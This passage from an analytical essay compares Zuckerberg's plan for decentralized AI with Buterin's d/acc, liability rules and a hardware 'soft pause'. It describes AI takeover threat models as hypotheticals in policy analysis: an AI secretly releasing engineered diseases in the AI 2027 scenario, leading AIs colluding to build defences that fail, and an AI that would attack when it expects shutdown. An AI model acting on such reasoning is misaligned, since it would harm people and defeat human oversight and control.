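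| Capacity | Meta decides how much is free and sells the rest | The holder must buy or rent hardware |
| The next model | Meta can supply it automatically | The holder gets it only if Meta publishes its weights too |

Most people won't buy two expensive computers to run a model at home, but they can still benefit from downloadable weights. Seven hosting platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day it came out, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can use the same model on another. Muse Wonder customers who dislike Meta's rules have to switch to a different model.

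Zuckerberg promises agents with a "fully private mode" in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. He compares this to WhatsApp, where encryption hides messages from the company. An agent is harder to protect because the model has to work on the text itself, whereas WhatsApp's servers only pass on scrambled text. The agent's text must be readable somewhere, perhaps on the user's own device or in a sealed part of a data centre that even its operator can't look into. Daly complains that Zuckerberg gives no design or delivery date, and adds that encrypting messages doesn't settle what happens to backups, advertising profiles, the record of the agent's actions or the data it sends to other companies.

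Meta has a reason to want that data, since nearly all of its revenue comes from advertising. Daly challenges the promise by citing the $5 billion penalty Meta agreed to pay in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. Meta also already offers developers nearly the opposite of a private mode. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a service that has the same weights as the ordinary one but costs much less, in exchange for letting Meta train its models on what developers send and receive.

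A working private mode would be a gain for users, because Meta couldn't exploit or hand over data it couldn't read. But Meta would still decide which model answered, what that model refused to do and whether the service continued.

The compute auction would change who gets extra capacity. Zuckerberg claims in Meta's August essay that it would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price. An auction could do that and still leave many people without any extra compute. Suppose Meta has 100 units to sell. A trading firm would pay up to $20 a unit for 90 of them. Fifty tenants, each in a dispute with a landlord, each want one unit but can pay only $5. In one common design, all winners pay the highest losing bid, which here is $5. The firm gets its 90 units for a quarter of the most it would have paid, ten tenants get one unit each, and the other 40 get nothing.

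No compute goes to waste in this example, and the price is low. But the 40 tenants lose because they have little money, even if the unit would have mattered more to them than to the firm. Meta's free service is supposed to meet their needs. Daly objects that Zuckerberg uses "access" both for a free assistant that plans weekend recipes and for the compute needed to fight a major lawsuit or discover a drug. How much the free service includes would therefore matter more than the auction's design, and Meta would decide how much to include. Meta already plans to offer Muse Wonder first to paying subscribers of its agent.

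### A board that the founder can replace

Zuckerberg writes that having any one person decide how to deploy superintelligence is not in his interest, Meta's or the world's. He says Meta is therefore giving its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He admits that Meta is founder-controlled, but says the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases. He encourages the other labs to adopt similar oversight.

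Meta already had criteria of this kind. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. If the board can refuse to approve such criteria, it has some influence over every model that follows. Its power to review a particular release matters much less unless a failed review stops the release, and Zuckerberg doesn't say that it would. He also doesn't say who will give the directors evidence or whether the directors will publish their findings.

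The release of Muse Spark Open was an early chance to see the process in use. Meta announced that the model had met the thresholds its framework requires and promised a full evaluation report, but did not mention the board. The directors may well have reviewed the model, but readers can't tell from the announcement whether they did.

Their independence is also limited because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), an October notice to shareholders, seven Chan Zuckerberg holding companies own about 316 million Class B shares, which carry about 56.1 per cent of the votes. On 20 October these companies approved a change to Meta's charter by written consent. Meta needed no other shareholder's approval and held no meeting.

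The change will make his control last longer. From January 2027 Meta will have a third class of shares, Class C, which carry no votes. It can issue any number of them to raise money, pay employees or buy other companies without reducing the holding companies' 56.1 per cent of the votes. If it issued voting shares to other people for these purposes instead, new votes equal to about 12 per cent of the present total would reduce the holding companies' share to half (56.1 out of 112.2).

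The same transaction shows that independent directors have some formal power. Under the law of Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, a board must adopt a charter change before shareholders can approve it, so Zuckerberg's votes alone were not enough. A special committee of independent directors examined the plan and unanimously recommended it. Zuckerberg also signed an agreement that restricts how he can sell his Class C shares and makes future Class C dividends depend on "extraordinary stock price targets". However, these measures protect investors. Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and a release that harmed other people might still be profitable.

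If Zuckerberg wanted to release a model that the directors thought unsafe, they could withhold approval, put their reasons in writing and resign publicly if he went ahead. He could then lose employees and customers, and regulators could step in. But Daly points out that someone with a majority of the votes can elect and replace directors. The board could therefore delay and embarrass Zuckerberg, but he could eventually replace it if it kept refusing.

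Outside checks don't have this weakness, at least if Meta can't choose the checkers. *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter published on 1 October by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on its decisions about users' posts, called for independent oversight of AI companies. Zuckerberg has moved some way in this direction. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that he said in mid-September that it was up to each company to make sure its AI was safe. Two weeks later, after a lunch with President Trump, he described commitments by several companies to internal risk assessments and external audits. B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026) quotes him as saying that company leaders would review the auditors' reports. Audits would give Meta's directors evidence that didn't come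 only from Zuckerberg's staff, but under the arrangement he described, the company would still make the decision.

### What the government would get

Zuckerberg also wants to give the government more power. He proposes that, before training ends, leading labs give the government technical staff and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's unfinished weights that labs save regularly during training. A late checkpoint can do much of what the finished model will do, so government teams could use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public, including any attackers, got the finished model.

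He prefers this to a review that begins only when a model is ready, and he doesn't want a rigid timetable for every release. The government was already asking for more access when he made his proposal. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House publicly pressed Meta to join a voluntary programme under which OpenAI, Google and others submitted their latest models for review.

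Starting early makes sense, since repairing a hospital's or a power company's software can take longer than training the last part of a model. But a checkpoint can't fully substitute for the finished model, which may gain dangerous abilities late in training or only once developers connect it to other tools. Each copy that leaves the lab also gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

The rest of the plan also relies on central authority. Labs would help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems, and the government might get "some period of advantage" in using new models. Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips to slow foreign labs, and he wants the state to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials. These measures serve his rule that defenders must always have more power than bad actors. The government would become much better at acting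 against individuals. But the labs and their boards would still decide what to release, and the government would have no general right to stop them.

Zuckerberg recognizes the danger and calls it a constant tension in democracy. He starts from the liberal idea that people naturally hold all rights and agree to give up some for the common good, so he thinks people should have personal superintelligence unless a restriction is truly necessary. He therefore wants to strengthen the government without weakening or delaying anyone else's agent. The government would get its checkpoints and engineers, the public would get the finished model without a meaningful delay, and the private mode would protect what people told their agents.

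This answer fits poorly with the rest of Zuckerberg's theory. He treats power as relative when he imagines one litigant with a superintelligent lawyer, since the danger comes from the other side not having one. By that reasoning, people can lose power to a government that gets models earlier and has more compute, even if nobody takes anything from them. An AI that finds flaws in a power station's software could also find flaws in a journalist's phone, and he proposes no court order or public record to control which the government looks for.

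He could reply that police already have more weapons than most citizens, and that courts and elections keep them in check. That is a fair reply in a working democracy, but it is less reassuring about a government that is becoming a tyranny, the danger he says he wants to prevent. Daly accepts that some version of the proposal may be defensible for critical infrastructure, but calls it "an alliance between the most powerful technology companies and the security state".

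The private mode also makes it harder for Meta to help the police. If Meta can't read a conversation, it can't notice that someone is using it to plan an attack or hand the conversation over. It could still look at payments or unusual patterns of use. It could also build the agent to report suspicious requests, but then the mode would no longer be fully private. If someone runs downloaded weights instead, the police may have no provider to ask. Zuckerberg wants privacy, open models and help for law enforcement, but he doesn't explain which should take priority when they conflict.

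### Trusting Meta to do it

Many critics of the essay object to Zuckerberg more than to decentralization. Mike Masnick's Techdirt column *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) mentions that 404 Media called the essay "deranged" and that TechCrunch called it "exactly why people don't like AI". Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg that concentrated control is dangerous, and with basically everything Zuckerberg says about open models, including that developers should be free to train models on other models' outputs.

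Masnick thinks Zuckerberg is the wrong person to argue for decentralized AI. He says that nobody did more than Zuckerberg to close off a social web that anyone could once build on, and that Facebook sued a company that tried to build on its platform. He adds that Zuckerberg began warning about concentrated power at about the time Meta began losing the AI race, and that Meta's support for openness almost always seems to serve its market position.

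None of this makes the case for decentralization wrong, and Masnick doesn't say it does. But it matters for Meta's plan, because much of the plan consists of promises the company would have to keep for years, such as the private mode, the free service and a board that can say no. A company's past behaviour is good evidence of whether it will keep such promises. Weights that Meta has already published depend much less on its good faith, because people who had downloaded Muse Spark Open would still have the model if Meta gave up on openness. Nobody can recall open weights, which makes them risky but also protects users if Meta changes its mind.

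Daly objects that Zuckerberg offers only two options, central control or distribution by Meta, and this objection also applies to Meta's own power. Besides audits and liability for harm, Daly suggests enforcing existing privacy law, making data centres pay their full costs, funding public research and demanding evidence before schools and hospitals adopt these systems. He presumes Zuckerberg left these measures out because most would constrain Meta.

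Zuckerberg's position is less stark than this suggests. In the essay, he asks for an industry-wide version of the board process, and seven weeks later he backed external audits. But the more of these measures he accepts, the more his plan depends on rules that neither users nor their agents make. Some of those rules could also help with the problem he cares about. For example, a well-enforced privacy law would give people some power over Meta even if they never owned a model or won an auction for compute.

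## Buterin's defensive, decentralized acceleration

Vitalik Buterin wants attacks to fail whoever launches them, so that people need neither equally strong rivals nor a strong ruler to be safe. Zuckerberg's balance of power, by contrast, works poorly against someone who doesn't mind losing. Buterin set out his idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and defined it more tightly in *d/acc*, published on 5 January 2025. He favours technologies that shift the offence-defence balance, meaning how cheap and effective attack is compared with protection, towards defence without giving central authorities more power.

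The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential", and "acc" for acceleration. "Differential" comes from an older idea in the effective altruism movement of developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, published two days after the 2023 essay, Nielsen (2023) credited Buterin with combining many ideas that people often think are in tension.

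### Mountains and steppes

Buterin argues that free and decentralized societies last where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He thinks someone may also pose as a protector and stay in power permanently.

His main example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to the cantons, settles major questions by referendum, and has a president whom many locals can't name. He credits its survival to political skill, but also to its mountains. He says the same of the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, who lived for centuries outside the control of any state. Water protects island states in the same way. On the Eurasian steppe, invaders could ride across open grassland, and Buterin calls the result the exact opposite of a governance utopia.

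These examples are selective, and others that fit less well are easy to find. The Zaporozhian Cossacks lived on the steppe and elected their own leaders for about two centuries, so self-government can arise in open country, although Catherine the Great destroyed theirs in 1775, roughly as Buterin would predict. Communist Albania is a worse problem for him. It was mountainous, and its dictator Enver Hoxha covered it with well over 100,000 bunkers, but those defences kept foreigners out without protecting Albanians from his rule. Even Switzerland did not let women vote in federal elections until 1971.

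Denmark is flat, small and free. Since 1949 it has relied for its defence on NATO, and so mostly on the United States. It needed a protector, as Buterin's theory implies, but it still governs itself.

Buterin himself addresses the counterexample of medieval Europe, where castles made defence easy but benefited the lords. He says the goal of d/acc is defence like Switzerland's, not like the lords'. Castles were expensive, so few people had one, and they protected their owners from the peasants as well as from the king. Easy defence therefore protects whoever owns the defences, and if that is a ruler, it may make tyranny more secure. This is why d/acc needs decentralization as a separate requirement.

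Buterin drew another argument for defence from a failed experiment. Gitcoin Grants, which funds public projects in the Ethereum community, gives extra money to projects with many small donors. After some Twitter influencers received a lot of money in the fourth round, Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea, and he concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on whom to punish than on what to support. He thought this was why even very democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board.

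Good defences reduce the number of such decisions. If computers are secure, nobody needs to chase every hacker across borders, and if vaccines arrive quickly, there is less reason to go after people who spread a disease. I think this argument is stronger than the one from geography, because it explains how a technology could reduce the demand for central authority, not just make it harder to impose.

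### Four fields of defence

Buterin distinguishes four kinds of defence. Two are physical, one large-scale and the other biological. The other two concern information. He uses "cyber defence" for cases where reasonable people easily agree on who the attacker is, such as a break-in to a bank account, and "info defence" for cases where they may not, such as a misleading post.

Buterin thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure compared with missile shields as a form of large-scale physical defence. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine online after the Russian invasion. But one company, SpaceX, runs Starlink and can decide where it works. Solar panels and batteries, which he added in 2025, fit d/acc better because a household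 that owns them can keep its lights on when the grid fails without needing a company's permission.

An air filter is a simple example of biological defense. It removes airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus, and it is very hard to use as a weapon. Balvi, a fund that grew out of Buterin's accidental windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, has paid for air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka, the United States and elsewhere, and it insists that the projects be open source. Buterin compares this work to that of the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water. Those waterworks protected everyone, but public authorities built most of them, often with compulsory powers, so the protection relied on central authority.

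In cyber defence, Buterin emphasizes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A person could prove to a website that they are a citizen of some country, and that they haven't already registered, without revealing which citizen they are. The site could then keep out spammers without anyone holding a list of names. Zupass, an app that works this way, handled tickets for thousands of people at the Devconnect conference in 2023.

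Such proofs are reliable only if the mathematics behind them is sound. In October 2026 Buterin warned that AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital assets, private messages and blockchains, according to Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. A decentralized system still has a single point of failure if all its parts rely on the same cryptography.

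Buterin's favourite info defence is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. If X showed the most popular notes, the larger political camp would always win. Instead, the algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. At its core is a prediction of how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

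*rating* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is an overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness to people in general. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ, the note's slant is *f*ₙ, and their product is positive when the two match. The algorithm finds the numbers that best fit everyone's past ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. A penalty steers the fit toward attributing good ratings to shared viewpoint where possible. X shows a note only if its *i*ₙ is high enough.

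Suppose 150 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 50 have a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, ignore the penalty and assume all raters are equally generous.

| | Helpful, camp of 150 | Helpful, camp of 50 | Helpful, all 200 | Score without slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 96% | 10% | 74.5% | 53% |
| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The partisan note wins the popular vote, but the bridging note wins once the algorithm removes the effect of viewpoint. The last column is the average of the two camps' scores, so the size of each camp no longer matters.

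Because a note needs support from opposing camps, it can repeat a mistake that both share, and a fact that one camp strongly dislikes may never appear. Ratings also take time to arrive, and by then many people have read the post. As AI gets better at imitating people, it will probably become easier to run thousands of fake raters who pretend to disagree and then all support the same note. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results, but it owns the system and could switch it off at any time. Buterin would like something similar built into web browsers to cover the whole internet.

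### What goes wrong without each part

In the 2025 essay, Buterin explains d/acc by imagining what happens when people give up one part of it.

Buterin criticizes the strategy of spreading AI as fast as possible with little attention to defence. He accepts that it may prevent a dictatorship by the particular group its supporters fear. But if attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over to prevent one. He adds that the strategy has no good answer to the risk of AIs disempowering humans as a whole. His criticism applies to simply publishing every model's weights, but less to Zuckerberg's plan, which would also repair critical systems early and restrict dangerous materials.

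Others want defence but accept central control. Buterin cites Bostrom's "freedom tag" as the extreme case and closed-source medicine as a mild one. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He points out that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and that compulsory measures caused a lasting political backlash. The virus's origin is still disputed. Governments also sped up the vaccines by paying for them in advance, so the pandemic is mixed evidence against central control, although it does show that a central mistake affects everybody.

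A third group wants to decentralize defence but slow technology down. Buterin thinks slowing down would mean giving up too much, since technology has done people so much good, and that it can't last in a free world because whoever cheats gets ahead. He allows that restraint has worked for a while in some areas, such as nuclear weapons. He also makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thinks would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. The cheating problem applies to this exception too, and he knows a delay would be hard to enforce.

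### The argument with effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological progress in general. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, who posts as "Beff Jezos". Buterin is quite sympathetic to e/acc. He thinks American regulators are far too slow to approve drugs, and he has called d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc.

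He is less keen on its enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks makes sense only if the leading power is, and will remain, reliably on the right side. He also doubts that markets choose the right direction by themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because countries signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of research that governments and companies funded because people were worried about the climate.

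These examples show that people can sometimes steer technology. But the ozone treaty was an easy case in one respect, because industry could switch to other chemicals without any country losing much. A company or country that is ahead in AI may have a great deal to lose.

In a March 2026 podcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. Buterin compared a single actor in control of frontier AI to a country with a nuclear monopoly. So both men fear concentrated power, and they disagree mainly about whether competition is enough to prevent it.

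Some evidence supports Verdon, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But dangerous abilities spread just as quickly as useful ones. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, the attackers can start at once, while the defenders may have to update a million old machines or install filters in a million buildings. The argument for accelerating selectively is that going faster helps only if the defences are in place first.

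### From tools to a merger with machines

Better defences don't settle who would control a superintelligence, which Buterin calls the elephant in the room. In 2023 he considered putting a single international project in control, but found that people didn't trust anyone to run it. He asked his followers whether they would rather have advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by one group for ten years. Most chose delay in all nine polls, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body, and in seven polls they did so by at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample of the public.

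He also considered what he called "polytheistic AI", in which many companies build many AIs so that none becomes much stronger than the others. Zuckerberg proposed something close to this three years later. Buterin doubts that it would be stable. Ethereum similarly tries to keep any one program from running more than half of its network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but only because people made a deliberate effort. With superintelligence, the strongest AI could pull ahead by improving itself, and then nobody would be strong enough to restore the balance. Even if the AIs balanced each other, Buterin thinks humans might end up as their pets.

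His own route keeps people inside the system. It has three stages:

1. Build AI as tools and avoid highly autonomous agents. An image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture is an early example.
2. Use virtual reality, wristbands that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces to shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds.
3. Arrive at a superintelligence that is a tight combination of people and machines, perhaps with uploaded minds.

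Buterin thinks such a system is less likely to do something completely contrary to human values, because a person takes part at each step. He wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work because he finds the prospect of a closed company with access to people's brains frightening.

Competition is a problem for this route, and Buterin himself raises it against other visions of the future. He thinks the human captains of *Star Trek* would soon lose out to ships run entirely by computers. A human who is part of a merged mind would face the same pressure. He imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. Suppose a merged system does 99 per cent of its work at that speed and leaves 1 per cent to the human brain. The total time is 0.01 + 0.99/1,000, or about 0.011 of what the human alone would need, so the system is about 91 times as fast as a person. The AI without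 the human would be about 11 times as fast as the merged system. If the human does 10 per cent of the work, the merged system is only about 10 times as fast as a person.

Faster interfaces help with communication, but they don't make the brain think faster. To keep up, people would have to change their brains or do less and less of the thinking. The merger could still work if laws or customs held back fully independent AIs, but someone would have to enforce those limits.

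Companies have not waited for the first stage either, as agents like Meta's Muse show. In a 2026 a16z interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin discussed the risk of relying too much on automated systems and what he calls "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. He also discussed why learning and thinking for yourself may matter more as AI improves.

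### Forcing technology to spread

Buterin returned to the problem of unstable balances in *Balance of Power*, an essay dated 30 December 2025. It starts from the fear of three forces: big government, big business and what he calls the "big mob", meaning crowds that act together. People also need all three. Governments keep order, companies make things, and crowds produce Wikipedia, though they also produce witch-hunts. Buterin wants each to do its work without becoming strong enough to dominate.

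Economies of scale make this difficult. Suppose one company is twice the size of its rival and, because of its size, grows by 12 per cent a year instead of 10. After 40 years it will be about four times its rival's size. In the past, large organizations were clumsy, and their ideas and employees moved to competitors, which slowed their growth. Buterin thinks both limits are weakening. Automation makes it easier to run a huge organization, and a company can now sell people the use of a product without letting them inspect or change it.

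He therefore wants to force more diffusion. Some rules already do this, such as the European Union's requirement that phones share a standard charging port, or bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. One of his new proposals is a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is, modelled on the EU's carbon charge on imports. A company that shared its technology with everyone would pay nothing. He also favours "adversarial interoperability", or building things that connect to a dominant company's service without its permission, such as an independent app for a social network that lets users choose how to sort their own feed.

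Under such a tax, Meta would presumably pay little on Muse Spark Open and much more on the closed Muse Wonder, which would give it a reason to publish its best model and not just an older one. But an official would have to judge how proprietary each product was, and the government would have to be strong enough to make some of the world's richest companies pay. There's nothing wrong with using a strong government to restrain big companies, since constitutions work in much the same way, but Buterin's tax would depend on central authority to spread the technology.

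A tax that rewards sharing could also reward the release of something dangerous. Buterin recognizes that more actors will be able to do catastrophic harm as technology spreads, and he relies on the defences d/acc would build to make a world with many powers safe. If the tax spread technology before those defences existed, it could make catastrophic harm more likely.

### Who decides what counts as defensive

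A tax or subsidy needs a definition of "defensive", and Buterin admits that the word has unclear borderline cases. Nuclear weapons favour attack, whereas he thinks nuclear power favours neither side, and a technology may play different roles at different times. He compares the word to "freedom", which people find useful even though they disagree about whether high taxes reduce it.

One way to test whether a technology favors defense is to ask what happens when the attacker has it too. An attacker gains almost nothing from an air filter. A missile shield protects a country's cities, but it may also let that country attack others without fear of retaliation. A program that finds software flaws helps whichever side uses it first and can act on the results. Much of d/acc's list passes this test easily, but people most need an answer for the products most useful to both sides, including general-purpose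 AI.

For now, funders such as Balvi choose what to pay for. Buterin wants more people to share that choice and has proposed a system called "deep funding". Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers all the remaining questions, and the system uses the mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This could make funding fairer, but it measures only how much a project contributed, so a project could score highly for contributing to a weapon. Jurors would still have to decide what was worth protecting and from whom.

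A private fund can make mistakes about this without doing much harm, because other funds can support what it rejects. The vagueness is a bigger problem for a government that bans or taxes technologies. Funding is also important for d/acc. In January 2025, Buterin wrote that the leading projects in most of its fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were still proprietary.

### Can defence keep up with a superhuman attacker?

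The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling was that people may not have time to build all these defences. They could if strong AI were 50 years away, but if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, governments also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a future of this kind. In its bad ending, an AI called Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects AI to take longer than the scenario does, but his main objection is that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest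 AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors.

Buterin roughly estimates how much three measures could reduce the spread of airborne disease. Better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to stay home by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He thinks a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

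Each measles case is usually said to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, which is just enough to stop the spread. Dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease keeps spreading. The result also depends on how widely the equipment is used. If half of all infections happen in places without better air, the first factor falls from 4 to 1.6 and the total from 18 to about 7. Buterin's estimate is plausible if nearly everyone has the equipment, but not if only some offices have filters. An engineered disease could also be worse than measles.

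Defence needn't work perfectly, though, because Buterin wants it to deter as well as protect. Suppose an AI values total victory at 1, a failed attack at 0 and peace at 0.8. It gains from attacking only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to win, so defences that give an attack a one-in-four chance of failing would deter it. If the same AI expects people to shut it down soon, and so values peace at only 0.1, it would attack with a one-in-nine chance of winning. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that already has a comfortable position, which is the case Buterin describes, but it doesn't deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

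The plan also works only if physical security is run by local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control, the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't control information so thoroughly that people lose interest in defending themselves.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on choices that governments make now. He is more optimistic about hacking than most experts are. He expects that developers with powerful AI will eventually find every serious flaw before they release their code, and says that if millions of superintelligent copies can't produce secure software, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good reply to the scenario, but it has little bearing on the years before defenders have such tools. His evidence that bug rates are falling is also weak, because the trendline came from a survey compiled by an AI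 research tool.

Buterin wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device, serves their interests and helps them resist persuasion. A superintelligent persuader would then face a human with a slightly less superintelligent adviser. Nobody knows how far the adviser can fall behind the persuader and still be useful. He suggests starting with politicians, officials and programmers, since their decisions may matter most in a short crisis.

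This assumes that the defenders' AIs are on the defenders' side. If the strongest AIs cooperate with each other, as they do in the scenario, they could design defences that don't work, and people might not be able to tell. The world therefore needs at least one capable AI outside the coalition. Buterin more or less agrees. He says defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up, which is why he thinks hostility to open weights has become riskier. But defence then depends on AI spreading first, which also gives more people the means to attack. He adds that making frontier AI more capable isn't good just because it is done openly.

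Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's criticism in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #125* called the critiques good. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* reports that Kokotajlo agreed people could produce more defensive technology if AI took longer to arrive. That leaves Kokotajlo and Buterin disagreeing about how much time there is and how far ahead the leader will be.

A harder problem is that an attacker can choose the field. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that strong defences in some fields can compensate for weak ones in others. Cannons made castles useless, for instance, without making war clearly easier to win overall. This is reasonable if the attacker wants to conquer and rule a country, because an invader has to win in many ways at once, but much less so if the attacker only wants to kill people. If three kinds of attack each fail 99 per cent of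 the time and a fourth fails half the time, the average failure rate is about 87 per cent, but an attacker who chooses the fourth kind will succeed half the time. Secure software doesn't protect people from a biological virus, and Buterin concedes that his biological defences don't cover "mirror life" (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones.

Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and does not propose relying on defence alone. He would also slow down superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no exemption for militaries, and he has proposed legal liability and an emergency cut in computing power to buy time. He still opposes a single leader. In December 2026, he rejected Scott Alexander's plan for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for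 AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

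## Buterin's emergency brake on computing

In *d/acc*, Buterin offers two ways to buy time in case AI is very risky and only five years away. The first is to make people pay for the harm AI does. If that isn't enough, he would give international bodies the means to switch off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two, which he calls a soft pause.

Buterin wants rules that won't go out of date. California's bill SB 1047, the main American proposal of 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune. Buterin disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open source, because very few models cost that much. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million, and other developers began to spend more on running their models and relatively less on training them. He also thinks that if a superintelligence causes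 a catastrophe, a military will probably be responsible, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

### Who should pay for the harm

Under a liability rule, people who are harmed can sue whoever is legally responsible. Legislators don't have to define a dangerous model in advance, because a court looks at the damage afterwards. Buterin considers four groups that could be liable.

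| Who is liable | What the rule rewards | Who could pay | How it works for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Choosing AI that does only what its user intends | Large companies, but not most individuals | Well, if the victims can find the user |
| Deployers, who offer a model as a service | Blocking dangerous requests | Mostly companies with assets | Poorly, because people can run the model themselves |
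| Developers, who build the model | Testing and safeguards before release | Mostly companies with assets | Partly, but somebody else may have removed the safeguards |
| Owners of equipment that an AI takes over | Securing computers and laboratories | Cloud companies and hospitals, but not most small owners | Equally well, whichever model the attacker used |

Buterin likes user liability best in principle, because the user decides exactly what the AI does. It would push companies to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of agents that might act on their own. It would also give them less reason to close their models or spy on their customers. The usual objection is that many users are poor or anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so the company would still want to sell a safe product. This reply works for ordinary accidents,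 but not for epidemics, because the person most likely to start one is not the average customer.

He therefore accepts some liability for deployers and developers. He describes it as a tax on control, meaning that people who keep control of what they build must use part of that control for the public's purposes. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control and would be less liable. This assigns blame fairly, but it could reward a company for releasing a dangerous model instead of guarding it. Buterin thinks the problem is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. They still were in December 2026, but their lead is so short that open models may soon have any dangerous ability that closed ones have.

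Making equipment owners liable is the most original of the four ideas and fits d/acc best. A hospital that might have to pay if an AI hijacked its servers would have a strong reason to secure them, and a laboratory would have the same reason to secure its DNA synthesizer. The rule applies even if nobody finds the attacker, and regardless of who trained the model. But it makes one victim of an attack pay another, which will seem unjust to an owner who took reasonable care.

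All four rules are weakest for the largest disasters, because nobody can lose more than they own. Suppose a $1 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000, which saves society $100 million on average. But a company worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves the company only $500,000 on average, less than it costs. Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer could cover $1 trillion, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

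Buterin admits that liability doesn't reach militaries either. A military can be the user, deployer, developer and owner at once, and people can rarely sue it in any of these roles. The United States, for example, has kept its immunity from claims over wartime combat and injuries in foreign countries, and its Supreme Court has given some protection to contractors who build what the military specifies. Owner liability could still help indirectly, because it would make other people's computers harder for a military's AI to hijack.

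### How the soft pause would work

Buterin would turn to the soft pause only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. A simple version would require owners to register their AI hardware and let inspectors verify where it is, so that governments could order it shut down. His more advanced version would work without an order:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted component into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
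2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign a digital message. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation.
3. The component checks the signatures. If it has all three, the hardware runs for another week. If any is missing, the hardware stops.
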